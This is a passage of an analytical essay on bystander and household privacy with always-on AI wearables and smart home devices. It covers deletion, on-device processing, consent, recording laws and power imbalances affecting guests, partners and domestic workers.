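The main objection to designs that delete audio is that a searchable transcript or a learned profile can reveal just as much. This objection is largely right about Bee Pro. Deleting the audio has real benefits, because it prevents anyone from replaying the friend's voice, copying it or studying its tone. But the friend is probably more worried about the hosts' colleagues learning about the drinking or the job search, and a transcript is easier to search and forward than hours of sound.

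Korshakov's own figures support the objection. A typical wearer captures about ten million tokens (the units of text that language models process) a year, or around 20,000 words a day at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Korshakov thinks a week of this is enough to learn "virtually everything" about a person. This is an engineer's estimate rather than a study, but Korshakov built the product and has little reason to exaggerate how sensitive its data are.

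If Bee's encryption works as described, it keeps the transcript from Amazon's employees and from thieves who break into Amazon's servers, but the host can still read, search and share it.

The objection is much weaker against Live Rewind, because the text disappears along with the audio. Siri Recap is in between. Its summary contains less than a transcript, but even a summary as short as "stopped drinking, looking for a new job" reveals both secrets.

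Profiles are harder to assess, because the table lists only records that a customer can find and delete. If Bee has already noted a recurring theme or drafted an email about the friend's job search, deleting the transcript may not remove the note or the draft. Amazon acknowledges that systems it has trained on Alexa data can outlast the data. One accidental recording would contribute very little to such a system and would be unlikely to harm the friend, but the friend could never withdraw its contribution.

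Deleting audio can also harm the guest. Apple warns that summaries may omit or misunderstand important details. A CNN reporter who used Siri Recap for weeks found that it got some things "very wrong", according to a November 2026 headline reposted by EPIC, a US privacy group. If a summary wrongly records that the friend has started drinking again, nobody can check it against the recording. Keeping the summary for less time would reduce this risk without keeping the audio.

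### What local processing costs

Much of an always-on assistant's work no longer needs a server. Apple's newest watches can recognise a siren or a doorbell without a phone nearby, and with a recent iPhone they can transcribe speech. Dittmar and colleagues tested other Apple features on a Mac running 2025 software. Proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran locally, while summarising a selected text, turning it into a table and drafting an email reply used Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The Mac switched between the two without notifying the user and had no setting to allow only local models.

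The Apple server model that Dittmar and colleagues tested was weaker than its competitors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led by 16.7 to 22.8 per cent, depending on how the team phrased the questions. On a harder version of the test, Apple's model sometimes reasoned in circles, and the median wait in those cases was 22 seconds. Apple's model may have performed worse because it was less capable, not because of the privacy protections. Apple and Google announced a new model in January 2026, during the tests, but the model answering the team's requests didn't change before the tests ended in March, so these results describe the older one.

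Evidence about local assistants in homes is thinner. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026) reviews systems built around a small server in the house. Such servers can now run language models that interpret commands, plan actions and hold a conversation. These models have billions of parameters, which is small by current standards. Some designs keep everything local. Others, such as HearthNet, store the home's state and the rules about who may do what on a local device but can send harder reasoning to an outside model.

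One study in Zhou's review found that small models were good enough for some steps of a task but not for others. Vague requests such as "turn the other one off too" are also difficult, because a record of earlier conversation isn't enough to interpret them. The assistant also needs to know what is switched on and what the household usually wants. A local server can supply that information without sending it outside the home. But most tests of these systems use virtual or simulated homes, so they can't establish how often a local assistant would misunderstand a real family.

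Zhou recommends that devices process data locally by default, use cloud services only when the user authorises them, and record each time they do. That would give the couple more say than Apple's automatic choice does. Zhou also warns that local systems are not inherently safer. A box in the hallway that stores years of data about family life would keep that data from Amazon, but anyone who could log in to it might learn a great deal about everyone in the house.

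Buyers bear part of the cost. Siri Recap and Live Rewind require one of Apple's newest watches and an iPhone 16 or later, whereas the watch's siren and doorbell alerts work with an iPhone 11. A faster chip doesn't guarantee local processing. NewsBricks credits the faster chip in Amazon's new Echo Dot with quicker responses, but Amazon still says Alexa sends recordings of requests to the cloud.

Agents that work unprompted are the hardest to run locally. An assistant that follows up with a plumber for three days has to store the details of the job and keep running while its owner's phone is off, whereas a timer needs no memory once it has rung. Bee's engineers chose a server with lasting memory for that reason. A home server could do some of the same work, but the household would have to buy it, leave it on and keep it secure.

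## Notice and consent for people who do not own the device

Notice and consent can protect a dinner guest only if the guest learns about the device and agrees to it, whereas deletion and on-device processing can protect a guest who never learns about it. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes a test without notice or consent. Cox set Apple's Siri Recap to run all day and wore the watch to a café. It summarised a chat with the barista, who didn't know it was listening, and then the barista's conversations with other customers about holiday plans and a drunken night out. Cox was typing in a corner and hadn't consciously heard some of the details in the summary. At home, the watch had also summarised Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room.

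Apple designed the feature to favour the wearer's own conversations, but in one reporter's test of the beta software, it still included people who had no chance to object. A single test can't establish how often this happens.

### Four conditions of valid consent

Consent is valid only if it is informed, specific, free and revocable. It is informed if the person knows beforehand who will collect what data and why. It is specific if it covers a stated purpose, so agreeing to one use doesn't permit another. It is free if the person can refuse without suffering for it, and revocable if they can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The GDPR sets similar conditions and also requires a clear action that signals agreement, so a guest doesn't consent just by staying at the table.

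European law doesn't always require consent. An employer may have another legal ground for recording a meeting. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, which may include a host recording a dinner. The four conditions are still a good way to judge whether a guest or a client has really agreed.

A host who wears a Bee can easily inform a guest by mentioning it. Getting specific consent requires more explanation, because "Do you mind if this takes notes?" leaves out the mood reports and shopping suggestions that Bee can also produce. The guest mostly can't revoke consent, because they have no account and can only ask the host to delete the notes. Deleting only the guest's remarks is also awkward with Siri Recap, which doesn't label speakers. The host would have to find those remarks by hand or delete the whole summary.

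It is harder to tell whether the guest consents freely, because refusing or leaving could spoil the evening. For Mint's *Your Apple Watch can listen in on conversations*, a reviewer wore an Apple Watch and a Bee for a week and found that people were surprised to learn the devices were recording them. Amar Ujala's *कलाई पर बंधी घड़ी सुन रही है आपकी बातें*, a Hindi summary of the review, adds that nobody refused outright when asked. Some may have minded but been too polite to say so.

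The client in the office meeting can often refuse more easily than a friend can, because the manager wants the client's business. The employee is in a much weaker position. The client's main problems are knowing about the recording and being able to control it. Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026) points to recent American wiretapping cases over AI note-taking tools that perhaps only the meeting's host could switch off. If the client withdraws consent the next day, someone may already have forwarded the summary.

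Asking permission is unpleasant for the wearer too. Eadicicco (2026, *AI devices that see, listen and record*) tried a Bee, a Plaud recorder and Meta's glasses for several months. Asking felt odd at a game night with friends and even in a meeting with one coworker, and the devices often stayed in a backpack or a drawer. The reviewer with the watch and the Bee grew tired of asking at a birthday party, switched both off and felt relieved. Though no one designed it, this awkwardness protected the other guests much as friction-in-design would.

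Relying on wearers to ask permission before recording protects people only when the wearer feels they should ask. The San Francisco Standard's *AI wearables are quietly listening to everyone in Silicon Valley* (2025) describes a picnic where several company founders wore recorders. One of them, whose company makes such a device, said that permission to record is "just assumed".

### Contextual integrity at the dinner table

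When nobody asks for consent, it is a poor guide to whether information is being shared appropriately. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity instead judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting. It describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes. The table applies these parameters to the friend who says over dinner that they have stopped drinking and are looking for a new job.

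| Parameter | The friend tells the hosts | A host's Bee records it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The friend | The host's device |
| Recipient | The two hosts | Amazon's servers, and anyone to whom the host forwards the notes |
| Subject | The friend | The friend |
| Type of information | Health and work | Health and work, and perhaps a guess about mood |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, between friends | Automatically, under settings the host chose |

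Only the subject parameter stays entirely the same. Under the theory, such a change is a reason for suspicion, and we then judge whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Sometimes it might. The reviewer who wore the Bee had seen relatives live with dementia and thought the technology could have helped them. If the host had dementia, a friend might well accept notes of the evening, though probably not shopping suggestions based on them.

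Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so a flow can be appropriate under the theory without it. If the friend collapsed, the hosts could tell the ambulance crew about the drinking without asking. A flow can also be inappropriate even though somebody agreed to it, for example if a guest accepted it out of politeness.

Its weakness is that it relies on norms, and norms for wearable recorders are still forming. At the founders' picnic, recording may already have fitted the norms. Anyone who judges a flow only by what people now expect will approve of more recording as recording spreads, so the judgment has to depend mainly on the question about the purposes of the setting.

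### Where wearers and bystanders disagree

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these expectations for camera glasses by surveying 293 bystanders and 232 wearers in mainland China. The "wearers" included potential buyers, and fewer than a quarter of them had ever used such glasses. Each person rated six scenes from their assigned perspective, using seven-point scales. The scenes were a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

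Bystanders were more concerned about privacy than wearers, averaging 5.07 against 4.59. The gap was widest, at 0.79 points, for the private party among friends. That scene is the closest to the dinner, and the gap suggests that hosts may underestimate how much their friends mind. The two groups' concern did not differ significantly for the meeting room.

The survey also covered ten specific demands, including knowing a recording's purpose, having it deleted automatically and being asked beforehand. Wearers and bystanders agreed on more of these than the paper's title suggests. They disagreed most about control, with bystanders wanting significantly more than wearers would give on two of the ten demands, data sharing and prior consent. In the gym, the gaps were 1.04 and 0.81 points respectively.

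Between 65 and 90 per cent of bystanders, depending on the scene, said they would act in response to being filmed. Most would avoid the camera, which does little to prevent audio recording. Only 26 to 51 per cent would ask the person wearing the camera to stop. In the professional setting, 35 per cent would accept the recording, compared with 10 to 15 per cent elsewhere. If people respond similarly in real meetings, a manager can't treat silence as agreement.

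Participants responded to imagined scenes, and most were well educated. Wang and colleagues also recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from wearers' existing enthusiasm for smart glasses. Assigning participants to the two roles at random would have separated the effect of that enthusiasm from the effect of the role.

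### Lights and sounds

A recording light is the most common form of notice, and people often miss it. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested the lights beside laptop webcams in *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015). Only 45 per cent of participants noticed the light while they worked on the computer, and 5 per cent noticed it while they did a paper task in front of it. A larger on-screen warning with a live picture from the camera raised these figures to 93 and 59 per cent. The experiment is old and concerned people's own screens, but a guest has even less reason to watch a device the host is wearing. BGR notes that Bee's green light isn't immediately visible when the device is worn on the wrist.

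A guest who sees a light also has to know what it means. According to The San Francisco Standard, some AI recorders light up while recording and others glow when they are off. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 41.3 per cent of bystanders and 35.3 per cent of wearers considered the lights on camera glasses sufficient. Respondents complained that the lights were too small, hard to see in bright surroundings, meaningless to people who didn't know the product, and easy to cover.

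Tamper detection addresses only the last complaint. Meta's glasses disable the camera if the wearer covers the light, but one researcher whom Wang and colleagues interviewed thought that two millimetres of tape could defeat the check. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey have asked Meta for its own test results on tampering and on situations where bystanders can't see the light. Their letter, which Fox Rothschild summarises, also asks about AI features that use the camera without turning on the light. Tamper detection can't help with those features because the light is already off.

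A sound can alert people who are looking elsewhere. Apple's Live Rewind plays a chime when the wearer activates it, even if the watch is on silent. The watch then displays the 15 seconds of speech before the chime, so people are warned before they say more, but too late for what they have just said. Siri Recap can run all day, but it makes no sound and shows an icon on the watch instead.

Sound alerts were the most popular addition in the survey, with support from 71.7 per cent of bystanders and 58.6 per cent of wearers. They were less popular when people thought about using them. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten pairs, each with a design or privacy researcher and a user of camera glasses, about twelve ways to protect bystanders. Sound alerts got mediocre ratings, and one user imagined how awkward a sudden loud voice would be while taking a photograph. However, half the researchers chose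 them for semi-public places such as meeting rooms, where one announcement at the start could cover everybody.

Even perfect notice does not give people a way to stop what they have been told about. One of the glasses users asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

### Gestures, markers and messages between devices

Several research designs let bystanders refuse to be recorded. With gesture recognition, the camera stops recording when it detects an open palm and treats a thumbs-up as consent. Bystanders can also wear a marker, such as a printed code or an infrared light, that signals cameras not to record them. Neither method requires a name or an account, but both require the person to know about the camera. Both also work only if the maker has built the device to detect and obey the signal.

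None of the ten glasses users chose gestures for public places. Several people that Wang and colleagues interviewed objected to gestures and markers on principle, because they make the person at risk do the work. One researcher compared wearable markers to victim-blaming. Another participant preferred telling the wearer not to record. Speaking up is surely simpler than using a printed code at a dinner for three, but a guest has to be willing to do it.

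Glasses could broadcast their recording status to nearby phones, much as Langheinrich's hypothetical office building announced its microphones to visitors' devices. The interviewees rated this 5.05 out of 7 for privacy protection but only 3.45 for social acceptability, and one with industry experience expected phone makers to block it. A bystander's phone can also broadcast a stored preference, such as "do not film me", to the glasses.

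The most ambitious version is a negotiation platform, which sends each person a request to allow or deny the recording. It comes closest to meeting the conditions for valid consent because it could state the purpose of the recording and log a later withdrawal. The glasses users rated it 5.8 for privacy and 2.6 for usability. One user pointed out that at a tourist site they might have to ask a hundred people and would miss the moment they wanted to film. Children and others without a smartphone could not respond to the request.

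A meeting has fewer people and a fixed start, so stored preferences are more practical there. Wang and colleagues describe an office where coworkers save their preferences in advance and their devices share them as the meeting begins. Photographing the whiteboard might need no further permission, but recording the discussion would trigger a spoken alert so that people could agree or object. Nobody has tested this proposal. As described, it would also serve coworkers better than an outside client, who has no preferences stored in the company's system. The system would need to default to not recording until the client answered.

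Designers can easily let people withdraw consent for future recordings, but applying that withdrawal to old recordings is difficult. A guest could change a stored preference in seconds, but the change wouldn't remove a summary already in someone's email.

All these ratings come from 20 people who looked at descriptions, pictures and mock-ups. They are useful for finding objections but are weak evidence of how families or offices would behave with a working system.

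### Blurred faces and places without recording

A camera can also protect bystanders without any action on their part by blurring every face by default and restoring a face only when that person agrees. The software has to detect the faces in each frame, but it doesn't have to identify them. Restoring a face later is harder because the system must keep the original, preferably encrypted so that only the person shown can release it. This gives bystanders a choice, but the device has still captured their faces.

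The interviewees rated automatic blurring well for privacy, at 5.6 among researchers and 5.4 among users. One user, who could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge, expected blurring to reduce that number. Others saw problems with distinguishing a video's subject from passers-by, and a researcher observed that people who don't know about the blurring will still feel uncomfortable. Blurring also doesn't protect bystanders' voices, such as that of a friend talking in the kitchen.

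Geofencing, which turns recording off in particular places, received the highest privacy ratings. Researchers gave it 6.8 and users 6.0, and 60 to 70 per cent chose it for sensitive spaces such as changing rooms. But satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another, and some interviewees disliked buying a product that won't work in some places. Siri Recap already has a voluntary version, in which the wearer can name places where it should never listen. A host could exclude the kitchen, but a guest can't do this or check whether the host has.

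### Recognising people who refuse

Suppose a dinner guest refuses to let the hosts' devices collect any data about them, and the devices are supposed to remember this at the next dinner. A device might do so by comparing every face or voice with a stored profile of the guest, which would mean keeping a biometric record of the guest despite the refusal.

One of the twelve mechanisms has this problem. People would register their faces with online platforms, which would notify them whenever they appeared in an uploaded video. A researcher told Wang and colleagues that this would mean building "an extremely dangerous dataset". The notification would also come too late, since the video would already be online.

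Apple has the opposite problem. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a review by Victoria Song of The Verge, who found that Siri Recap struggles to tell when the wearer is in a conversation because Apple doesn't train it on the wearer's voice. Song's watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. The lack of voice training may also help explain why Cox's watch collected other customers' conversations.

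One partial solution is to identify only people who have agreed to be identified. A watch could learn its wearer's voice and discard conversations in which that voice never appears. This would make other customers in a café much safer without requiring a stored profile of any of them. The watch would still have to compare each voice briefly with the wearer's, and the rule wouldn't protect a dinner guest who is talking to the wearer.

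The default has to change for guests. If a device recorded only people who had enrolled, guests could refuse without taking any action or creating a profile. But a meeting recorder would then leave gaps wherever an unenrolled client spoke, and a transcript of half a conversation can mislead. Many teams would find it easier to switch the recorder off. Rules about places and events avoid this problem, since a device that stays off in the dining room doesn't need to identify the people there.

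### One-party and all-party recording laws

US law lets many wearers record without asking. The federal one-party consent rule generally allows a person who takes part in a conversation to record it without telling the others. Most states have similar rules, but about a dozen, including California, require the consent of everyone in a private conversation. A host in New York, a one-party state, could therefore use a Bee wearable to record a dinner conversation with a friend without mentioning it, but a host in Los Angeles would need the friend's consent.

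A promise to delete audio may not exempt a company from recording and interception laws. Mondaq's *Apple's Siri Recap And The Rise Of Ambient AI* explains that federal and state laws can cover intercepting or transmitting speech even when no audio file survives. Amar Ujala reports that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks a device that keeps only a summary would probably still count as recording under California's rule.

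One-party consent is also limited to conversations that the consenting person takes part in, which matters more for always-on devices than it did for tape recorders. Cox took part in the chat with the barista but not in the barista's conversations with other customers, so a wearer in that position couldn't rely on their own consent for those. The wearer might argue instead that people talking aloud in a café don't expect privacy, or that the watch picked them up by accident, but both arguments would be less convincing for a therapy session.

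All-party consent laws protect guests and clients better, but they still require less than the four conditions. Under these laws, someone who keeps talking after a clear warning will often count as having consented, even if they don't know what the software will infer or stayed only because leaving would have been rude.

### Making the owner responsible

Manufacturers often leave it to the buyer to comply with these laws. According to CNews' *Телевизоры LG будут официально подслушивать своих хозяев* (2026), section 6(d) of LG's television terms, titled "Voice Recognition and Privacy Compliance", makes the owner solely responsible for getting consent from other people whose voices the television may record. If somebody objects, the owner has to turn off the microphone or voice recognition.

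An early CNews report relayed claims that the AI voice features on LG televisions were on by default and that owners who refused the terms would lose security updates. LG denied both in a statement of September 12, 2026, covered in Digital Trends' *LG addresses privacy concerns over voice recording and data collection*. LG said that voice recognition is optional, and that the television listens for its wake word locally and sends nothing unless it hears the word or someone presses a button. BGR's *Is Your LG TV Listening To Conversations?* found the denials hard to reconcile with LG's own terms. According to Slashdot's *LG Responds to TV Spying Allegations* (2026), critics replied that researchers had found the televisions keeping logs about their surroundings.

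LG acknowledged that nearby speech can be transcribed along with a command. It says each session lasts no more than about 18 seconds, according to ConsumerAffairs' *LG responds to smart TV privacy concerns*. If that is accurate, a visitor to a home with an LG television risks about as much as a guest near an Echo, and much less than one sitting beside a Bee. The clause about visitors is still unrealistic, because hardly anyone will warn a visiting friend about the television, and owners who never read section 6(d) won't know that they should.

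Bee and Siri Recap both leave the wearer responsible for getting other people's consent. Bee has no feature that asks them for permission before it starts recording. Apple advises users to follow local recording laws, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears*.

Klosowski, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to this arrangement in November 2026. Companies design these products to look ordinary and work in the background. Anyone near one would need to know which devices can record, how each signals that it is recording and which services it connects to. The companies expect owners to warn the people around them and follow their state's laws. Klosowski calls this unreasonable and says that consent doesn't work this way in practice.

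The companies generally defend themselves by pointing to other built-in protections, such as deletion and encryption. Apple also leaves Siri Recap off until the wearer turns it on, and TechRadar's *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations* notes that Bee has a light and that its link to Amazon shopping is opt-in. These measures reduce the risks after a recording is made, but only the light gives the guest any notice, and the wearer makes the opt-in choices.

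A better defence of making owners responsible is that somebody in the room has to ask for consent, and only the owner can. Amazon doesn't know that a friend is coming to dinner. We also mostly blame people who secretly record others with their phones, rather than the phones' makers. These are fair reasons to give owners some responsibility, but EFF's objection holds where the maker has made the owner's task harder than necessary. Guido Scorza, a former member of Italy's data protection authority, suggests in Mediafax's *AI-ul începe să ne asculte permanent* that the law could hold manufacturers responsible when their designs make it too easy to violate privacy.

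Apple could start by having Siri Recap play the chime it already uses for Live Rewind whenever it begins to follow a conversation. A friend at dinner would then have a reason to ask about the sound, and the host would have to answer. Some wearers would find the chime embarrassing and turn the feature off when they had company, as one reviewer did at a birthday party.

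## Unequal power inside the household

A chime on a watch helps a dinner guest who feels free to ask about it. People who live or work in the house may be less free to ask, because they depend on whoever controls the device for wages, housing or care.

### One account, several people

Many smart home products make one person the administrator, usually whoever set them up. Depending on the product, an administrator can watch through the camera remotely, play back recordings, change settings and decide who else has access. In the kitchen case, the partner who bought the speaker can do all of this, while the other can do only what that partner allows and may not find out when a setting changes.

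Somebody has to reset the password and pay the subscription, but the permissions that make this person the administrator also let them watch, restrict or exclude the others. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the person who installed a device generally set the terms of its use. In the own family of one domestic worker interviewed for the paper, the father had bought the cameras and only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. In many of the interviewees' own homes, a man had this role and women were "passenger users" who relied on him to change anything.

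### Domestic workers in Britain and Jordan

He et al. interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies, cleaners and caregivers, for an average of 74 minutes each. All regularly dealt with AI devices both in an employer's home and in their own. The researchers used the interviews to build a threat model, a structured account of what people want to protect, who could harm it and how. The workers wanted to protect their reputations, their jobs and recordings of themselves. The possible sources of harm included employers, employment agencies, relatives who controlled the devices at home, and the companies that store the data.

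AI made monitoring worse for some workers because the software interpreted what it recorded. They feared that employers would use cameras that detect crying to measure how fast they reached the baby. One nanny said such a camera had turned to face her while she was holding the child. She also found a previous worker's name still stored in an employer's system and wondered what it would keep about her.

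Agencies often supplied contracts with vague terms such as "CCTV", which could cover a camera that also detects sounds. Some migrant workers felt unable to refuse a heavily monitored job because they might lose their visa or future placements.

Many of the workers valued camera footage that could prove they had done their work or settle a dispute. One caregiver persuaded an employer to move a camera out of a bedroom, but other employers refused similar requests. The study by He and colleagues included no interviews with employers or agencies and no device inspections, so it describes what workers experienced and feared but can't show how often employers use crying alerts to judge them.

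*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares interviews conducted in Jordan before and after the country passed a data protection law in 2023. In 2022, researchers interviewed 30 people: eight domestic workers, seven members of households that employed such workers, seven policymakers, five activists and three experts in labour law. The paper reanalyses these interviews alongside 28 new ones from 2025, 16 of them with people from the original group.

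In 2022 employers mostly justified their cameras by citing safety and trust. By 2025 they more often argued that the cameras were legal, although it is unclear how the law applies inside private homes. "The law does not say we cannot use cameras," one employer said. Albayaydh and colleagues call this a "compliance paradox", because the law made people more aware of privacy but also gave employers a new way to justify watching. One labour law expert said that nobody checks whether people obey the law.

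Some workers questioned the cameras in 2022. By 2025 the homes had more connected devices, and workers mostly described adapting to them. Under Jordan's kafala (sponsorship) system, a migrant domestic worker can't change employers, resign or leave the country without the employer's written approval, so objecting is risky.

These interviews are good evidence that employers argue this way, but weaker evidence that the law caused more surveillance. Smart devices were spreading regardless of the law. In 2025 the researchers also asked household members about data protection law, which may have prompted some of the legal arguments. The employer who made the argument most bluntly, claiming a right to use cameras at home however they liked, joined the study only in 2025, so there is no earlier interview for comparison.

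### The household exemption

European employers can make a similar argument by pointing to the GDPR's household exemption, which covers a private person's "purely personal or household activity". It lets people write letters and keep address books without taking on the duties of a company. The exemption may cover the couple with the kitchen camera, but it can't cover Amazon, because only a natural person can rely on it.

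The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set an important limit in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), a case about a Czech family home. After years of attacks on the house, Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves. It recorded the entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, on a loop that only he could access. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the footage helped identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people in the street without their consent and without informing them.

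The court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, which contained the same exemption. It read the word "purely" strictly, and held that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. Ryneš had to follow data protection law, but the ruling didn't make his camera illegal. The law also allows for a family's interest in protecting itself. Protothema's *What cameras are allowed to see at home and in shops* (2025) reports fines of €6,000 on individuals in Greece who broke the rules with home cameras, after their neighbours took action.

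In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *Domestic CCTV* (2026) treats indoor cameras as exempt from data protection law if the homeowner uses them only for household purposes, though publishing the footage would probably end the exemption. Even where the law applies, the commission can't order a private person to take a camera down. The guide doesn't discuss people who work in the home.

*Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, applies to households that employ a visiting worker, such as a nanny or gardener, and routinely monitor that person. These households need a lawful reason for the monitoring, which can seldom be the worker's consent, and should choose the least intrusive method.

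The boundary is hard to draw. In a draft from early 2019, the ICO contrasted a babysitter or a plumber on a quick visit with a housekeeper or care worker. A weekly cleaner is somewhere in between. The monitoring is probably routine if the camera records every visit, but probably not if the account holder once checks the oven and happens to see the cleaner. In *Home is where the heart is*, van de Sloot (2023) asks whether the exemption still makes sense now that private people can so easily collect and publish sensitive data.

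Data protection law did apply in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a British dispute between neighbours heard in the County Court at Oxford. Mary Fairhurst sued Jon Woodard over several cameras and a Ring doorbell around his terraced house. The judge accepted the doorbell's filming, which would mostly catch Fairhurst only in passing, but not a camera trained on her side gate and parking spaces.

The judge also ruled against the sound recording. In an informal test, a similar doorbell picked up speech about 68 feet away, well beyond the range of its video, and the judge thought Woodard could have prevented crime with less intrusive recording. Woodard was liable for the sound recording even though owners couldn't switch it off at the time of the dispute. Ring added that option in a 2020 update.

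*Ryneš* and *Fairhurst* both protected people outside the house. Data protection law may give less help to someone inside it than to a neighbour walking past. But Fairhurst also won a harassment claim, based on Woodard's lies and threats as well as the cameras. That claim didn't depend on data protection law, so the household exemption shouldn't prevent a similar claim against someone in the same home.

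### Partners

An abusive partner who holds the account or knows the password can spy through a kitchen speaker without hacking it. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) summarises several studies of partner surveillance. One examined online forums about infidelity and identified methods ranging from shared accounts to router monitoring and recording devices. Another found more than 2,000 devices on sale that could be used to spy on a partner, many openly advertised for that purpose. A third, on connected home devices, found that abusers relied heavily on audio and video.

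*A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) also lists partner abuse, including coercive control and gaslighting, among the crimes committed through such devices. These studies explain how the abuse works, but not how common it is. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites lifetime rates of partner violence in the United States of 47 per cent for women and 44 per cent for men, but these figures include violence that involves no technology.

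Most of the features used for abuse are ordinary. A remote view that lets one partner check the oven also shows them who came to dinner, and it may keep working after they move out. In a study by Stephenson and others, cited by He and colleagues, survivors struggled to detect and stop the abuse because the devices were opaque, ownership was shared, and legal and practical support was weak. Unplugging the speaker would stop the surveillance but also alert the abuser that the victim had noticed.

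### Children and older relatives

Parents usually have good reasons to control a young child's device, but children also need some privacy, and more as they grow up. Some employers in the UK study asked their domestic workers to check what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, had said to a smart speaker. One nanny felt that this intruded on both nanny and child. He et al. suggest that the software should flag only worrying patterns instead of showing the adult a full transcript.

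*Ambient Intelligence Governance*, a short workshop paper on 14 three-generation families, found that younger adults typically became "governance gatekeepers" who managed the devices for everyone else. Older relatives felt "locked out", and some covered sensors or disconnected devices. Children and teenagers got around parental controls without the adults knowing. The paper gives few details about its 42 participants, so its findings are best treated as possibilities to look for in other homes.

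Someone who is monitored in one home can also monitor another person elsewhere. One caregiver in the UK study had put a camera in a parent's home, away from private areas, and it mostly stayed on standby until it detected someone. Caring for someone can also make it hard to respect their refusal to be monitored. If a father with dementia turns off the camera his daughter uses to check that he has eaten, she may have good reason to turn it back on, even if he would have refused it when he was well.

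### Testing the designs on the cleaner

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a home less dependent on one administrator. The British and Jordanian studies didn't test their proposals in real homes, but the kitchen case helps identify where each might fail.

If a system had several administrators, both partners could open the settings and see the recordings, and it would be harder for one to exclude the other without their noticing. A cleaner would gain nothing, since few families would make a cleaner an administrator. Two people could also now watch the cleaner from work instead of one.

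*Ambient Intelligence Governance* proposes that significant changes should require several people's agreement. But if everyone had an equal veto, a teenager could block a parent's limits, and an abuser could stop their partner from removing a camera. It would be better to let any adult in the home reduce sensing on their own, and require agreement only to increase it. But this rule would let a father with dementia switch off the camera his daughter relies on, so it would need an exception for care.

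Permissions could also depend on a person's role and on the room. A "worker" role might let a cleaner set a timer but not play back recordings, which would restrict the cleaner but not the employer. To protect the cleaner, the role would have to limit what the employer can do as administrator, for instance by blocking the live view during the cleaner's hours.

Limits on which rooms can be monitored would help live-in workers more. He et al. want British standards to prohibit surveillance in bedrooms and bathrooms, and one of their interviewees had worked in a home with cameras in her bedroom. But if the system relies on the owner to identify the room a camera is in, the owner can label a bedroom as a kitchen. The rule also would not protect the cleaner, who works in the kitchen.

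Workers could also have controls of their own. Albayaydh and colleagues suggest mechanical lens covers, which a cleaner could close without an account or an app. A cover wouldn't block the microphone, and an employer who checked the camera would see that somebody had closed it. A motorised cover that closed whenever anyone entered the kitchen would save the cleaner from having to explain why it was closed, but it would depend on software.

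He et al. also want people who aren't administrators to be able to inspect the data a device has collected about them and ask for it to be deleted. When a worker's job ends, the device should delete their data or remove whatever identifies them. A cleaner accused of theft might need footage to answer the accusation, so the right to inspect recordings should include a way to preserve them.

Another proposal, from He and colleagues, is a tamper-resistant display in the home that shows everyone in the room which sensors and AI functions are active, without needing an app. If the display also logged each use of the live view, the cleaner could learn that the account holder had watched from 10:40 to 11:15.

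A visible log can also expose the people it is meant to protect. If it listed spoken requests, an abusive partner might discover that the victim had asked for a solicitor's number. Sending the log to each person's phone wouldn't fully solve this, because some abusers get into a victim's phone in person or with the password, as Yang and colleagues describe. A safer log would record what administrators do, such as viewing or exporting data and changing settings, and leave out what other people say or ask. But if a victim with administrator rights opened old recordings to collect evidence, the log would still show it.

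### What design can do about dependence

Under all of these designs, domestic workers still depend on their employers for pay. One nanny in the UK study had seen a colleague slapped after their employer saw her on camera using her phone. When the employer later demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over at once. A lens cover would not have made it safe for her to refuse. An activist in Jordan said that what looks like acceptance among workers "is often survival". Better notice could even help such employers, who could point to the display and argue that the worker knew about the monitoring. Albayaydh and colleagues warn that where power is very unequal, rules based on transparency can make surveillance look legitimate.

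*Fairhurst v Woodard* concerned neighbours, but it is evidence that design still matters. Woodard told Fairhurst that a working camera was a dummy, and a friend of Fairhurst's had to photograph the cameras to look up what they could do. A reliable indicator would have made that lie much harder to tell. Ring's cameras also recorded sound whether or not their owners wanted it, so owners could record people who didn't know they were in range. The later update let owners turn the sound off, but having it off by default would probably have protected more people. Neither an indicator nor a change to the sound settings would have prevented Woodard's threats.

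Design works better against secret monitoring than against open coercion. It is also more useful when it doesn't require a dependent person to speak up, as with automatic deletion or a sound that always plays when someone opens the live view. Whether workers can object to monitoring they know about depends more on visas, contracts and other available jobs than on design. A cleaner with several clients who learns from a log that one of them watched for 35 minutes could complain or stop working there, but a live-in nanny whose visa depends on the employer might be unable to do either.

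## Workers' consent and collective say

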